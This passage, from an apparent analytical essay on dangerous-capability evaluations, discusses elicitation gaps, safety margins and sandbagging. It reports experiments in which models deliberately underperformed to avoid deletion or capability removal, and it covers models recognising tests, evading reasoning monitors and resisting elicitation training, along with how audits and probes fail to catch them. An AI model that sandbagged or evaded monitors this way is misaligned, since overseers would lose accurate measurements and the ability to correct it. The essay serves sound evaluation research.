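These figures measure the gap between models, not how far a test understated one model's ability. They matter because many readers treat a null result about an old model as a fact about AI. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was switched on. A policymaker who cites such a paper as proof that AI cannot do something is relying on a weak test and assuming that a capability is absent unless a test shows it. But the paper's conclusion might still hold for a newer model, and Gringras and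 Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests.

### Why the gap moves after release

People keep finding ways to do more with a released model, even if its developer never changes it. Users write better scaffolds and share prompts. Token prices also fall, so many people may later be able to afford an attempt that only a rich company could afford at release. The usual token budget for FrontierMath has risen from 100,000 to a million, and McFadyen and colleagues got further gains at ten million. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed improvements that people had made to finished models, such as better prompting and access to tools, and estimated that most helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

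Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, show mathematically how gaps in testing delay a warning. They put danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples. Evaluators report the highest level that any test demonstrates. A rate *r* describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. If the true level is *T*, the probability that evaluators report nothing above a lower level *y* is

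exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with *u* running from *y* to *T*.

If *r* is the same at every level, the integral is *r* × (*T* − *y*), and the reported level is too low by about 1/*r* on average. This bias is half a point when *r* is 2 and two points when *r* is 0.5.

Suppose that the threshold is 5 and that new models become more dangerous by one point per period until they reach 10. Evaluators who notice that models have crossed the threshold do so about 1.5 periods late on average at a rate of 0.5, and half a period late at a rate of 2. Evaluators may also never notice, and the chance of that depends heavily on where their tests become less sensitive.

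| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of never noticing, starting rate of 2 | Chance of never noticing, starting rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same at every level, threshold at 5 | Almost 0% | 8% |
| Falls to 0.1 above level 6, threshold at 5 | 9% | 41% |
| Falls to 0.1 above level 6, threshold at 8 | 82% | 82% |

(The rates are illustrative, and the percentages follow from the formula.)

In the last row, good tests of mild dangers don't help detect the crossing, because the threshold lies where the tests are weak. Small token budgets produce this pattern because they cut off long tasks but not short ones. A company could have an excellent record on easy tasks and still be very likely to miss the threshold crossing that matters. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing effort between tests near the current level and tests of more severe dangers.

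The formula is optimistic in that it includes an independent chance of detection at each new level, although one missing tool could make every test miss the capability. It also leaves out false alarms, so it can't be used to estimate how many more models would be wrongly restricted if the tests were more sensitive.

### Sizing a safety margin

If evaluators cannot remove the elicitation gap, they can allow for it with a safety margin. One way to size the margin is to multiply the measured time horizon by a factor for each source of error and compare the result with the threshold:

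measured horizon × elicitation × measurement error × later improvement < threshold.

Suppose the company measures a horizon of 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and the dangerous attack would take an expert 20 hours. The model seems safe by a factor of ten. Judging by the British figures, a larger budget might multiply the horizon by 7, to 14 hours, which is still under the 20-hour threshold.

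The next factor covers errors in the human times that define a horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that if those times are systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The factor of 2.3 comes from METR's software tasks, so applying it to hacking is a rough guess, but it would raise the company's figure to 32 hours, which would put the model over the threshold.

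The last factor depends on what the margin must cover. If it must cover new models released in the next six months, evaluators can use the trend between models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which gives a factor of about 3.2 over six months and a figure of roughly 100 hours. METR made a similar allowance, without giving a number, when it judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose two of the risks it studied. But if the margin must cover only the released model, evaluators need to know how fast people get better at using that model, and they have no comparable measurement of this.

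Multiplying the factors may also be wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor note that a larger token budget can partly make up for a poor scaffold, in which case the product overstates the gap. But many small shortfalls can compound into a large one. If nine independent features of a test each reduce a model's performance by 10%, only 39% of it remains.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", under which its tests should give warning before models had grown sixfold in scale. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly.

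Margins are becoming harder to estimate as models improve. UK AISI found that newer models gain more from larger budgets than older ones did, so a margin measured on last year's models may be too small. Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. According to Kinniment and colleagues, public models already reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, so a set of tasks that stops near 32 hours leaves almost no room to measure a margin above that.

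### When testers are better than attackers

Many attackers could not match the testers, although the argument so far assumes that they can. Professional evaluators know the model, have a version without safeguards and can use tens of millions of tokens on one attempt. In the laboratory trial, many of the novices never uploaded an image. METR's comparison suggests that an attacker who subscribes to a commercial coding product would get no more out of a model than METR does. The elicitation gap is defined by what a realistic user could obtain, so it can be negative. When it is, adding a safety margin to the result of an expert test would produce false alarms.

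Tests can also be easier than real attacks. Agents do worse on messy tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that their performance also drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it. METR's November 2026 report included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An attack that depends on that kind of judgment may be harder for a model than its coding scores suggest.

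These points are persuasive for a novice working alone soon after release, but weaker for attackers as a group. Testers have a few weeks, while attackers may have years. Only one attacker needs to find a better method and publish it, because a novice can download in minutes a scaffold that took an expert months to write. The argument also fails for well-funded states and for a model acting on its own. Evaluators should therefore set the margin separately for each threat, and for a lone novice it could be small or even zero.

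### Measuring the gap directly

Most of the evidence comes from general benchmarks and mixes several causes. A better experiment would test one model on one set of dangerous tasks while varying the tools, scaffold, number of attempts and budget, separately and in combination. That would show which shortfalls add up and which cancel out. The AI Security Institute's protocol could be a starting point. The institute is also working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks.

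To find out how the gap changes over time, evaluators would have to keep the release-day test tasks secret and retest the same model on them after six months and after a year, using the best methods then available. They could also have novices and moderately skilled hackers attempt the tasks with the model's help, to see how far ordinary users fall short of the testers. If later scores were rarely much higher across many models, a null result from a careful test would deserve considerable trust, and *w* would be small. If later scores often crossed a threshold that evaluators had judged out of reach after the first test, they could use the results to estimate *w* and set a margin. Better tools and bigger budgets may still fail to raise the score of a model that is underperforming on purpose, so evaluators need to test for that separately.

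## Whether models underperform on purpose, and whether testers can tell

If the invented company's model still never copies the file when given better tools and a larger budget, it could be sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines sandbagging as a model concealing its true capabilities.

Ordinary test errors, such as a missing tool or a small token budget, lower scores on harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones, so testers have many chances to notice them. A sandbagging model might do its best at mathematics and routine programming and fail only at the network attack, because that is the only task where a high score would bring restrictions. The gaps researchers have measured on general benchmarks are therefore little help in estimating what such a model is hiding.

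More testing doesn't reduce the risk that a model underperforms on purpose. Suppose ten teams test a model independently, and each has a 20% chance of eliciting it so badly that a capable model would fail. The chance that all ten miss the capability is about one in ten million. Now suppose that every team elicits well, but there is a 20% chance that the model underperforms whenever it recognises a hacking test. If it does, all ten teams miss the capability, so the chance of missing it is still 20%.

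Sandbagging can hide an ability a model has, but it cannot produce one the model lacks. The possibility of sandbagging therefore doesn't make a high score less informative, provided the score holds up after a check for cheating.

### Where the underperformance comes from

In strategic sandbagging, a model infers that a low score would serve some goal, such as avoiding retraining, and deliberately underperforms. This could happen without anyone planning it, on any test where the model finds a reason to score low.

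A developer can also train a model to do badly on tests, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to emit less during official inspections. Such a model needs no goal of its own and may not reason about underperforming at all. Outside evaluators are most vulnerable to this kind of deception because they depend on what the developer tells them. OpenAI assured METR in 2025 that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, which was meant to rule out this possibility.

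Finally, safety training can accidentally leave a model underperforming. Taylor and colleagues give the example of shallow "unlearning", where a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only stops the model from showing it. They also describe training against refusals that leaves the model performing worse without openly refusing. These cases involve no deception, and the developer may sincerely report that the capability is gone.

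Someone who steals the model's weights can try to recover the ability whichever of these explanations is true. The difference matters more to testers, because the transcript may show the model's thinking about whether to fail, but only if the model has to think before failing.

### What models have done when they had a reason

Two experiments from 2024 showed that models could sandbag, or underperform on purpose. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which critically compares research on AI scheming to the search for language in apes, describes both. In one, van der Weij and colleagues told a model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, and it answered correctly under control instructions. Because it was following instructions, the result shows that the model could sandbag but not that it was inclined to.

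Meinke and colleagues gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the questions right. They did not tell it to answer wrongly, but it scored lower than it did without the deployment condition, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. A sceptic can reply that the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat, and that the model may have read the sentence about deployment as a hint about what they wanted.

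Later tests weakened that reply but did not refute it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy overview by O'Brien, describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 took a chemistry test and found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. Nobody had instructed it to preserve itself, although the researchers had still invented the threat.

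Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports the same behaviour in OpenAI's next major model. GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. It deceived less often than o3 overall, but the rate depended strongly on the goals that testers wrote into its instructions, so the results partly reflect the test's design. These experiments are good evidence that models will sometimes sandbag when given a clear motive. They don't show how often a model would find such a motive in an ordinary hacking or biology test, where testers haven't supplied one.

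### Whether models recognise tests

A model that sandbags only on tests has to tell tests from real use. O'Brien reports figures on this from the UK AI Security Institute for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives several figures, some of them measured by Apollo, for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

| Model and setting | What the testers counted | Rate | Earlier model |
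|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests correctly identified as tests | 80% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed awareness of a test | 2.3% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding work at OpenAI | Runs whose reasoning showed awareness of a test | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's deception tests | Samples whose reasoning expressed awareness of a test | 41.1% | 27.7% |

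(The last row is for the second-highest reasoning effort. At the highest, Astra's rate was 50.6%.)

The gap between 80% and 2.3% means that testers who count only explicit remarks may greatly underestimate how often a model could recognise a test. It doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 was concealing anything, since a model able to spot a test might not be considering whether it is in one while it works.

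Anthropic has looked directly for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so, using a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short English descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, includes a simulated conversation in which the model supported a distressed user over many months and behaved well throughout. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, yet the tool's descriptions repeatedly referred to it as a graded exercise.

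Testers could try to make their tests look more natural. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests that larger models rely less on a prompt's format to recognize a test and more on the situation the prompt describes. If so, making the format more natural will help least with the most capable models, which are the ones testers worry about.

A model's recognition that it is being tested is a more serious problem for tests of propensity than for tests of capability. A model that knows it is being watched may behave better than usual, and Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. But a student who recognises an exam usually tries harder. On a capability test, recognition is a problem only if the model also has some reason to do badly, so a high recognition rate shows only that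 one condition for strategic sandbagging is met. METR (2026) has recommended investigating the subject more deeply.

### Reading the model's reasoning

The easiest way to check for sandbagging is to read what a model writes while it works. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether that writing can be trusted. The researchers put models in situations that induced them to sandbag, then replaced the reasoning behind each wrong answer with reasoning from a control run. In nearly every case, the original reasoning contained the decision to underperform, and replacing it restored the correct answer. The written reasoning therefore caused the failures rather than being made up afterwards to excuse them.

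Companies rely on this kind of evidence. Anthropic drew 500 transcripts from its automated biological and chemical tests of a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, and 300 from its hacking tests. Another model graded them for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. One transcript looked strange, but only because the model had garbled a command and lapsed into gibberish. By the rule of three, finding no visible signs in 500 transcripts suggests that they occur in fewer than about 0.6% of such runs.

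This is fair evidence about the tests that Anthropic sampled, but sandbagging would have mattered most on other tests. The 500 transcripts came from tests of whether the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and Anthropic had judged that it could. Its reassuring conclusion was that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Any sandbagging in biology would have been on the tests behind that conclusion, which the audit that Anthropic describes did not sample.

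Anthropic had made a similar check of 1,000 transcripts for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi summarised the company's reasoning as a bet that a sandbagging model would probably give itself away at least once, though not every time. He objected that this could stop being true just when the danger became serious.

How much testers can infer from a clean sample depends on how often a sandbagging model would leave a trace somewhere in it. If it would do so 90% of the time, a clean sample divides the odds of sandbagging by ten. At 10%, it multiplies the odds by 0.9, so the testers learn almost nothing.

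There are signs that this probability is falling. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. Compared with earlier models, Astra also includes less incriminating information in its written reasoning, has more control over what it writes there, and can do much more without writing any reasoning. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak calling the ability to monitor reasoning a core part of the company's safety strategy with "no good substitute now". Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling written reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

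OpenAI's finding comes from a test in which people told Astra to evade the monitors, so it is evidence of the model's ability to evade them rather than its tendency to do so. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also did not hide its hacking ability, and OpenAI classed the model as its first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. But OpenAI accepts that a monitor that sees only a model's actions would struggle to tell deliberate failure from inability, so testers will need other evidence if written reasoning becomes less revealing.

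### An auditing game with five models

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the alternatives in a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three benign. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models, and the tasks they sandbagged on, without knowing how the red team had made the models.

The sandbaggers were password-locked, so the researchers knew their true ability. Each had to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one task. Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on hacking challenges. The benign models had to score within five points of the originals the red team had made them from, but could have odd habits, such as Baobab's overuse of double negatives and Maple's occasional switching of languages while reasoning. The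 tasks covered general reasoning, programming, hacking, expert-level science questions and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The blue team could also consult a small model that it knew to be benign.

In a practice round with simpler models and 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. The real game had two phases. In the first, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To count as correct, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger and 50% or less for a benign model.

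| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Blue team's estimate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | **96%** |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking | **93%** | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | **49%** |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

(Bold marks a correct classification.)

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model benign would have got three right but missed both sandbaggers. After the first phase, the blue team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Its one correct classification in that phase, of Oak, was partly luck. It gave a 75% probability that Oak was sandbagging on hacking, which was true, but a 92% probability that Oak was sandbagging on general reasoning, where the researchers did not count it as sandbagging.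 These probabilities may be exaggerated, because the rules rewarded extreme estimates.

Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's wrong answers looked like honest mistakes, while the benign models' quirks looked suspicious. Changing the prompts failed because it raised some benign models' scores more than Cedar's. Even apparently irrelevant prompts sometimes raised scores, and the team never found a principled way to tell which improvements were signs of deliberate underperformance.

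The probes did better, but their results were mixed. A probe is a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and the blue team trained its probes to distinguish activity under instructions to be honest from activity under instructions to be dishonest. The probes correctly gave raised readings for Cedar across many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. They gave a false alarm for Maple, which disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations for comparison. They did not work at all on Oak, but the team discovered this through its own checks and disregarded them. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on their correct readings for Cedar, which was reasonable at the time because it had no way to tell which readings were reliable.

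The blue team got its best results from training. It took a single worked solution from a stronger model, trained the tested model on it repeatedly, and measured how its scores changed on the rest of the task. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, and rose most where it had been underperforming most. These results persuaded the team that Cedar was sandbagging.

The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on hacking. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking, and wrongly lowered its estimate. When the researchers tried a hacking demonstration after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, and they think this would have exposed Oak during the game. One demonstration recovered both sandbaggers' full performance on the demonstrated task, but only Cedar also recovered on other tasks. The blue team saw only Cedar's result during the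 game.

Training removed sandbagging more reliably than it revealed which models had been sandbagging, because some benign models also improved. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always replied in the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. Oak's result was also hard to interpret, since the password raised its score by only 13 points and the demonstration raised it by nearly three times as much. The size of an improvement is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

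After the game, the researchers tried other methods, now knowing which models were sandbagging. Adding random noise to a sandbagging model can disrupt whatever suppresses its performance. At the best noise level, the two sandbaggers scored on average 1.09 times their usual result on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 times on tasks where they did not. That difference is too small to be reliable. The researchers disagreed about whether a method for identifying interpretable features of the models' activity would have helped the blue team.

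In the game, the red team trained the underperformance in directly, so the sandbaggers had no need to reason about it, and reading their reasoning could not expose them. A dishonest developer could do the same. A model that sandbags strategically may be easier to catch because it has to reason about it, or harder because it adapts to the testers. Such a model may also be harder to restore by training than a password-locked one. The result of one in five shows that a competent team with several weeks' worth of labour can be confidently wrong. It is not an estimate of how often auditors succeed, because both sandbaggers came from the same Llama model, all the tasks had clear right answers, and there was only one blue team.

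Taylor and colleagues thought that models in 2025 probably could not reliably sandbag undetected without specific training. Astra's success against OpenAI's monitors makes that less reassuring.

### Odd scores and broken trends

Testers can also look for sandbagging in the pattern of scores. If each of the company's last three models got further into the mock office than the one before, and the new one does worse than all three while improving at everything else, the drop would need an explanation. But the same drop would occur without sandbagging if the developer had removed hacking material from the training data, or if the new model refused more often. The pattern is most useful as evidence when the earlier trend is steady and the company can rule out such causes.

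Expectations of this kind misled the blue team about Yew, one of the benign models in the game. Yew was an exact copy of the small reference model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it seemed larger. The team expected it to outperform the reference model and became suspicious when it did not, but Yew was not hiding any capability.

Uneven abilities are equally hard to interpret. The small reference model won or drew 97% of its tic-tac-toe games, better than some much larger models, so a larger model that simply played badly could appear to be underperforming on purpose. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a possible attempt to get half right and avoid attention, but Baobab was not underperforming on purpose.

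In multiple-choice tests, testers can shuffle the answers to see whether a model chooses by content or by position. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that models told to underperform prefer certain positions. The paper warns against using this preference as the only indicator, and its models were following an instruction rather than underperforming unprompted. These signs are good reasons to look harder at a result, but none is strong enough to establish that a model underperformed on purpose, and their absence is only weak evidence that it didn't.

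### If sandbagging is rare but undetectable

Let *s* be the probability that a model with the capability would sandbag without the testers noticing. Like *w*, the chance that elicitation failed, *s* sets a minimum chance of missing the capability that more attempts cannot lower. If a missed capability is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a company that starts from even odds that the model has the capability can release it only if *s* is below 1%, but one that starts from odds of one to nine can tolerate an *s* of up to 9%. Sandbagging that is too rare to matter for a weak model can therefore prevent the release of a strong one, and strong models are also better at recognising tests.

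Someone who assumes a capability is absent until shown would release the model, and if sandbagging is rare, they will usually be right. They could also argue that an undetectable fault is a poor reason to restrict anything, since one could suspect even a spreadsheet program of having it. But the suspicion is better founded for models, which, unlike spreadsheet programs, have been seen failing a chemistry test to avoid deletion. Testers who follow this rule also can't discover their mistake if a model is sandbagging, because the model withholds the evidence that would reveal it, and an attacker might be the first to demonstrate the capability.

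Under a strict presence default, by contrast, if a model can sandbag undetectably, its failures never rule anything out, and the company has to treat it as dangerous whatever the tests find. One way to avoid this is to show that the model cannot sandbag, though that becomes harder to argue with each generation of models. Google DeepMind tried to show this for Gemini 2.5 Pro by arguing that the model lacked stealth and awareness of its own situation.

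Better detectors would be of limited help, because most of the models they flag could still be false positives. If one model in a hundred sandbags, and a detector catches 90% of the sandbaggers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, only about 8% of the models it flags are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues instead recommend that developers train models on the dangerous task before measuring them, so that nobody needs to know which ones were holding back. Doing this for every model would add some cost and somewhat improve models that were not sandbagging, but it would reduce *s*. The size of the reduction depends on whether training recovers everything that a model can do.

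## Whether fine-tuning shows the most a model can do

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, testers give the model worked solutions and adjust its weights to make it more likely to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The invented company could train its model on transcripts of experts breaking into mock offices, or let it try thousands of times and reward it for each file it copies.

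Many evaluators hope that training can reveal capabilities that prompting misses. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the skill itself, so it can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't include a dictionary. Nobody can try every prompt, but training doesn't depend on finding the right one. If the model holds back for any reason, its training score suffers, so training should remove the cause. If the model still fails after training, evaluators have more reason to think it lacks the capability than they would if only prompting had failed.

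### What the inference from training requires

Clymer sets out the assumptions behind this hope in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* Training has to reach the underperformance, and then it has to remove it. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. Underperforming on the training tasks leads to a worse training score.
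3. Where underperformance leads to a worse score, training removes it, on the test tasks too.
4. Therefore, the trained model's test score is close to the best it would do in use.

"Close" is good enough if the company keeps a safety margin.

Premise 1 can fail if there are too few tasks, because random selection makes the training and test sets alike only when there are many. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and picks five at random for training. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task ends up in the test set and the model is never trained on it.

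Developers also make the training and test sets differ on purpose, so that they don't teach the model the test. A model that sandbags selectively can then perform well in training and still underperform on the test. In the auditing game of Taylor and colleagues, training on other tasks left Oak's hacking ability hidden. Another difference, which is harder to avoid, is that in supervised fine-tuning the model learns from text someone else wrote, but in the test it continues its own. A model that can tell the two kinds of text apart might imitate the demonstrations faithfully and still fail when it writes for itself. Clymer mentions mixing human and model text irregularly within each demonstration as a possible remedy.

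It takes less work to train the model once not to refuse and then prompt this "helpful-only" version on every test. Clymer expects this to remove a general aversion to harmful tasks, which would also appear during training, but not sandbagging concentrated on a few important tasks. When Taylor and colleagues tried it, refusals fell almost to zero, but the sandbaggers' scores on other tests generally got worse. Earlier researchers had more success, but often with training data much closer to the tests.

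Premise 2 depends on how good the grader or demonstrator is. A grader who can't tell an excellent attempt from a mediocre one rewards both equally, and a demonstrator who is worse than the model teaches it to do worse than it can. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with hidden abilities on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The trained models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their full ability, however many answers they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

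Even a skilled human may be a poor example for an AI to copy. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, and Clymer warns that a model might do much worse by imitating a person than by using methods that suit it. People can partly compensate by spending a week preparing or judging something that a model produces in five minutes. That may not be enough for tasks that people can't supervise at all. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that no technique they tested for such tasks worked reliably across three realistic challenges. Premise 2 is fairly likely to hold for the network attack, since anyone can see whether the model copied the file. It is much less likely to hold for advice on a laboratory method that no expert has tried.

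The main reason to believe premise 3 is that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule. "Do not refuse" is equally simple, and a few examples are enough to stop a model refusing. But if a model sandbags very rarely, removing the behavior barely improves its training score, so the behavior may survive. Developers may also be unable to train some skills directly. Clymer gives the example of a future model that can learn on the job over a month. It might develop this ability from shorter tasks, while developers might not know how to train the ability directly.

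Another weakness of reinforcement learning is that it can only reward what the model tries. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that models can be made to resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out their capabilities, although supervised fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered those capabilities.

### Attackers and the model itself

How much these doubts matter depends on what the company is trying to bound. Clymer distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. *Human-bounding* elicitation puts an upper limit on what people could get a model to do by prompting it, adding tools or training it. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation puts an upper limit on how dangerously the model might behave when something in real use triggers that behavior.

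When the concern is human attackers, the company can compare their labour and skill with its red team's. A red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger than the likely pool of lone terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get the model to carry out the attack, the terrorists probably can't either. This comparison doesn't help when the concern is that the model fails for testers but succeeds in use. The company then has to build a version of the model at least as dangerous as the real one could turn out to be, and the four-step argument is about whether training produces such a version. Many evaluations need both kinds of elicitation, because an attacker might benefit from an ability that the model had hidden from the red team.

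Both kinds are easier when the company controls the model, since it can repeat the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. A company that publishes the weights loses this option. Its red team would have to do as well as everyone who might ever work on the model, and Clymer doubts that a developer could match "the entirety of the ML research community".

### Unlocking models with known abilities

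Researchers test whether training removes underperformance by using password-locked models, whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues, who introduced such models, trained a capable model of about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when given the password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. They used separate problems for locking, unlocking and final testing.

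| Task | Problems | After training on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Close to the password score; a single demonstration often recovered most of it |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Close to the password score; a single demonstration often recovered most of it |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Improved after few demonstrations, but stayed well below the password score |
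| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Close to the password score, but only after a few hundred demonstrations |

The shortfall in explaining errors seems to come from the demonstrations. The reference explanations were good, but the locked model couldn't imitate them well. When the researchers instead used answers from the strong model used to make the lock as demonstrations, the score rose almost to the password level, but testers of a real model don't have such answers.

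Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject the researchers had never locked did little for the locked ones. This fits premise 1, since the training has to include some tasks on which the model is holding back.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable because its success depended on how the locked model behaved before training. When the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small and weak model, reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability to write code and explain errors. The results were worse in mathematics, because Pythia-1B is so bad at it that there were rarely correct solutions to reward. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning could not get started. The invented company has this problem too, because if its model has never copied the file, there is nothing to reward. The company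 could give partial credit for getting into the first machine, but Greenblatt and colleagues found that finer-grained rewards sped up training somewhat without changing the overall results.

Fine-tuning has also worked in most later experiments. In a 2025 study summarised by Jang and colleagues, Hofstätter and colleagues used password-locked models to compare several techniques, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning. Methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

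Fine-tuning may not be the only method that works this well. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a method that acts on internal activity in eleven password-locked models. The method needs a reference for what honest activity looks like, which came from running the models with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. It instead takes its reference from runs where the start of the answer is written for the model, which partly recovers the hidden ability without training or demonstrations.

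Both papers also use a harder test case, the circuit-broken model, which researchers train so that its internal activity, as well as its answers, changes when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting* treats such models as the limit of its method's robustness. A method that unlocks every ordinary password-locked model may therefore fail on a circuit-broken one.

### Why a real sandbagger may be harder to unlock

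The locks in these experiments are rather fragile. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their locked models on the weak model's poor answers. This should have taught the models nothing useful, yet correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Training on good answers may therefore work partly because almost any training would weaken the lock.

*An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* reports a clearer case, in which models sandbagged because their instructions told them to. The techniques that restored their performance worked by making them worse at following those instructions. A model with its own reason to sandbag would not need the instructions, so the same techniques might not restore its performance.

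Password-locking also makes the hidden skill unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this is partly because their models practised good answers during the locking itself. They had also added the lock to a finished model, and fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes. To test how much this mattered, they trained tiny models from scratch to compose simple numerical functions, with the lock present from the start. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later, but they did unlock, and the total number of examples was still small. This is somewhat reassuring about deeper locks, but an 18-million-parameter model trained on a toy task is very different from a frontier model that hides its hacking skill.

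A model that reasons about its situation could also adapt. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it might perform well wherever it suspects it is being trained, for instance on tasks with easily checked answers, and continue to sandbag elsewhere. Password-locked models can't do this because they follow a fixed rule.

Clymer reasonably replies that if the argument for premise 3 is right, it shouldn't matter much why a model underperforms, because training removes any simple habit that lowers the score. If training worked on a few very different kinds of artificial sandbagger, that would then be fairly strong evidence that it would work on a natural one. But this evidence is still weak for a company that can tolerate only a small risk. If training unlocked all eleven password-locked models in a study, the 95% upper confidence limit on training's failure rate would be about 24%, and that figure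 applies to real sandbaggers only if they resemble the eleven.

These experiments also can't test for abilities that nobody has yet seen. Researchers measure success against the model's score with the password, and they have no such score for a skill that they can't bring out by any means.

### OpenAI's worst-case training

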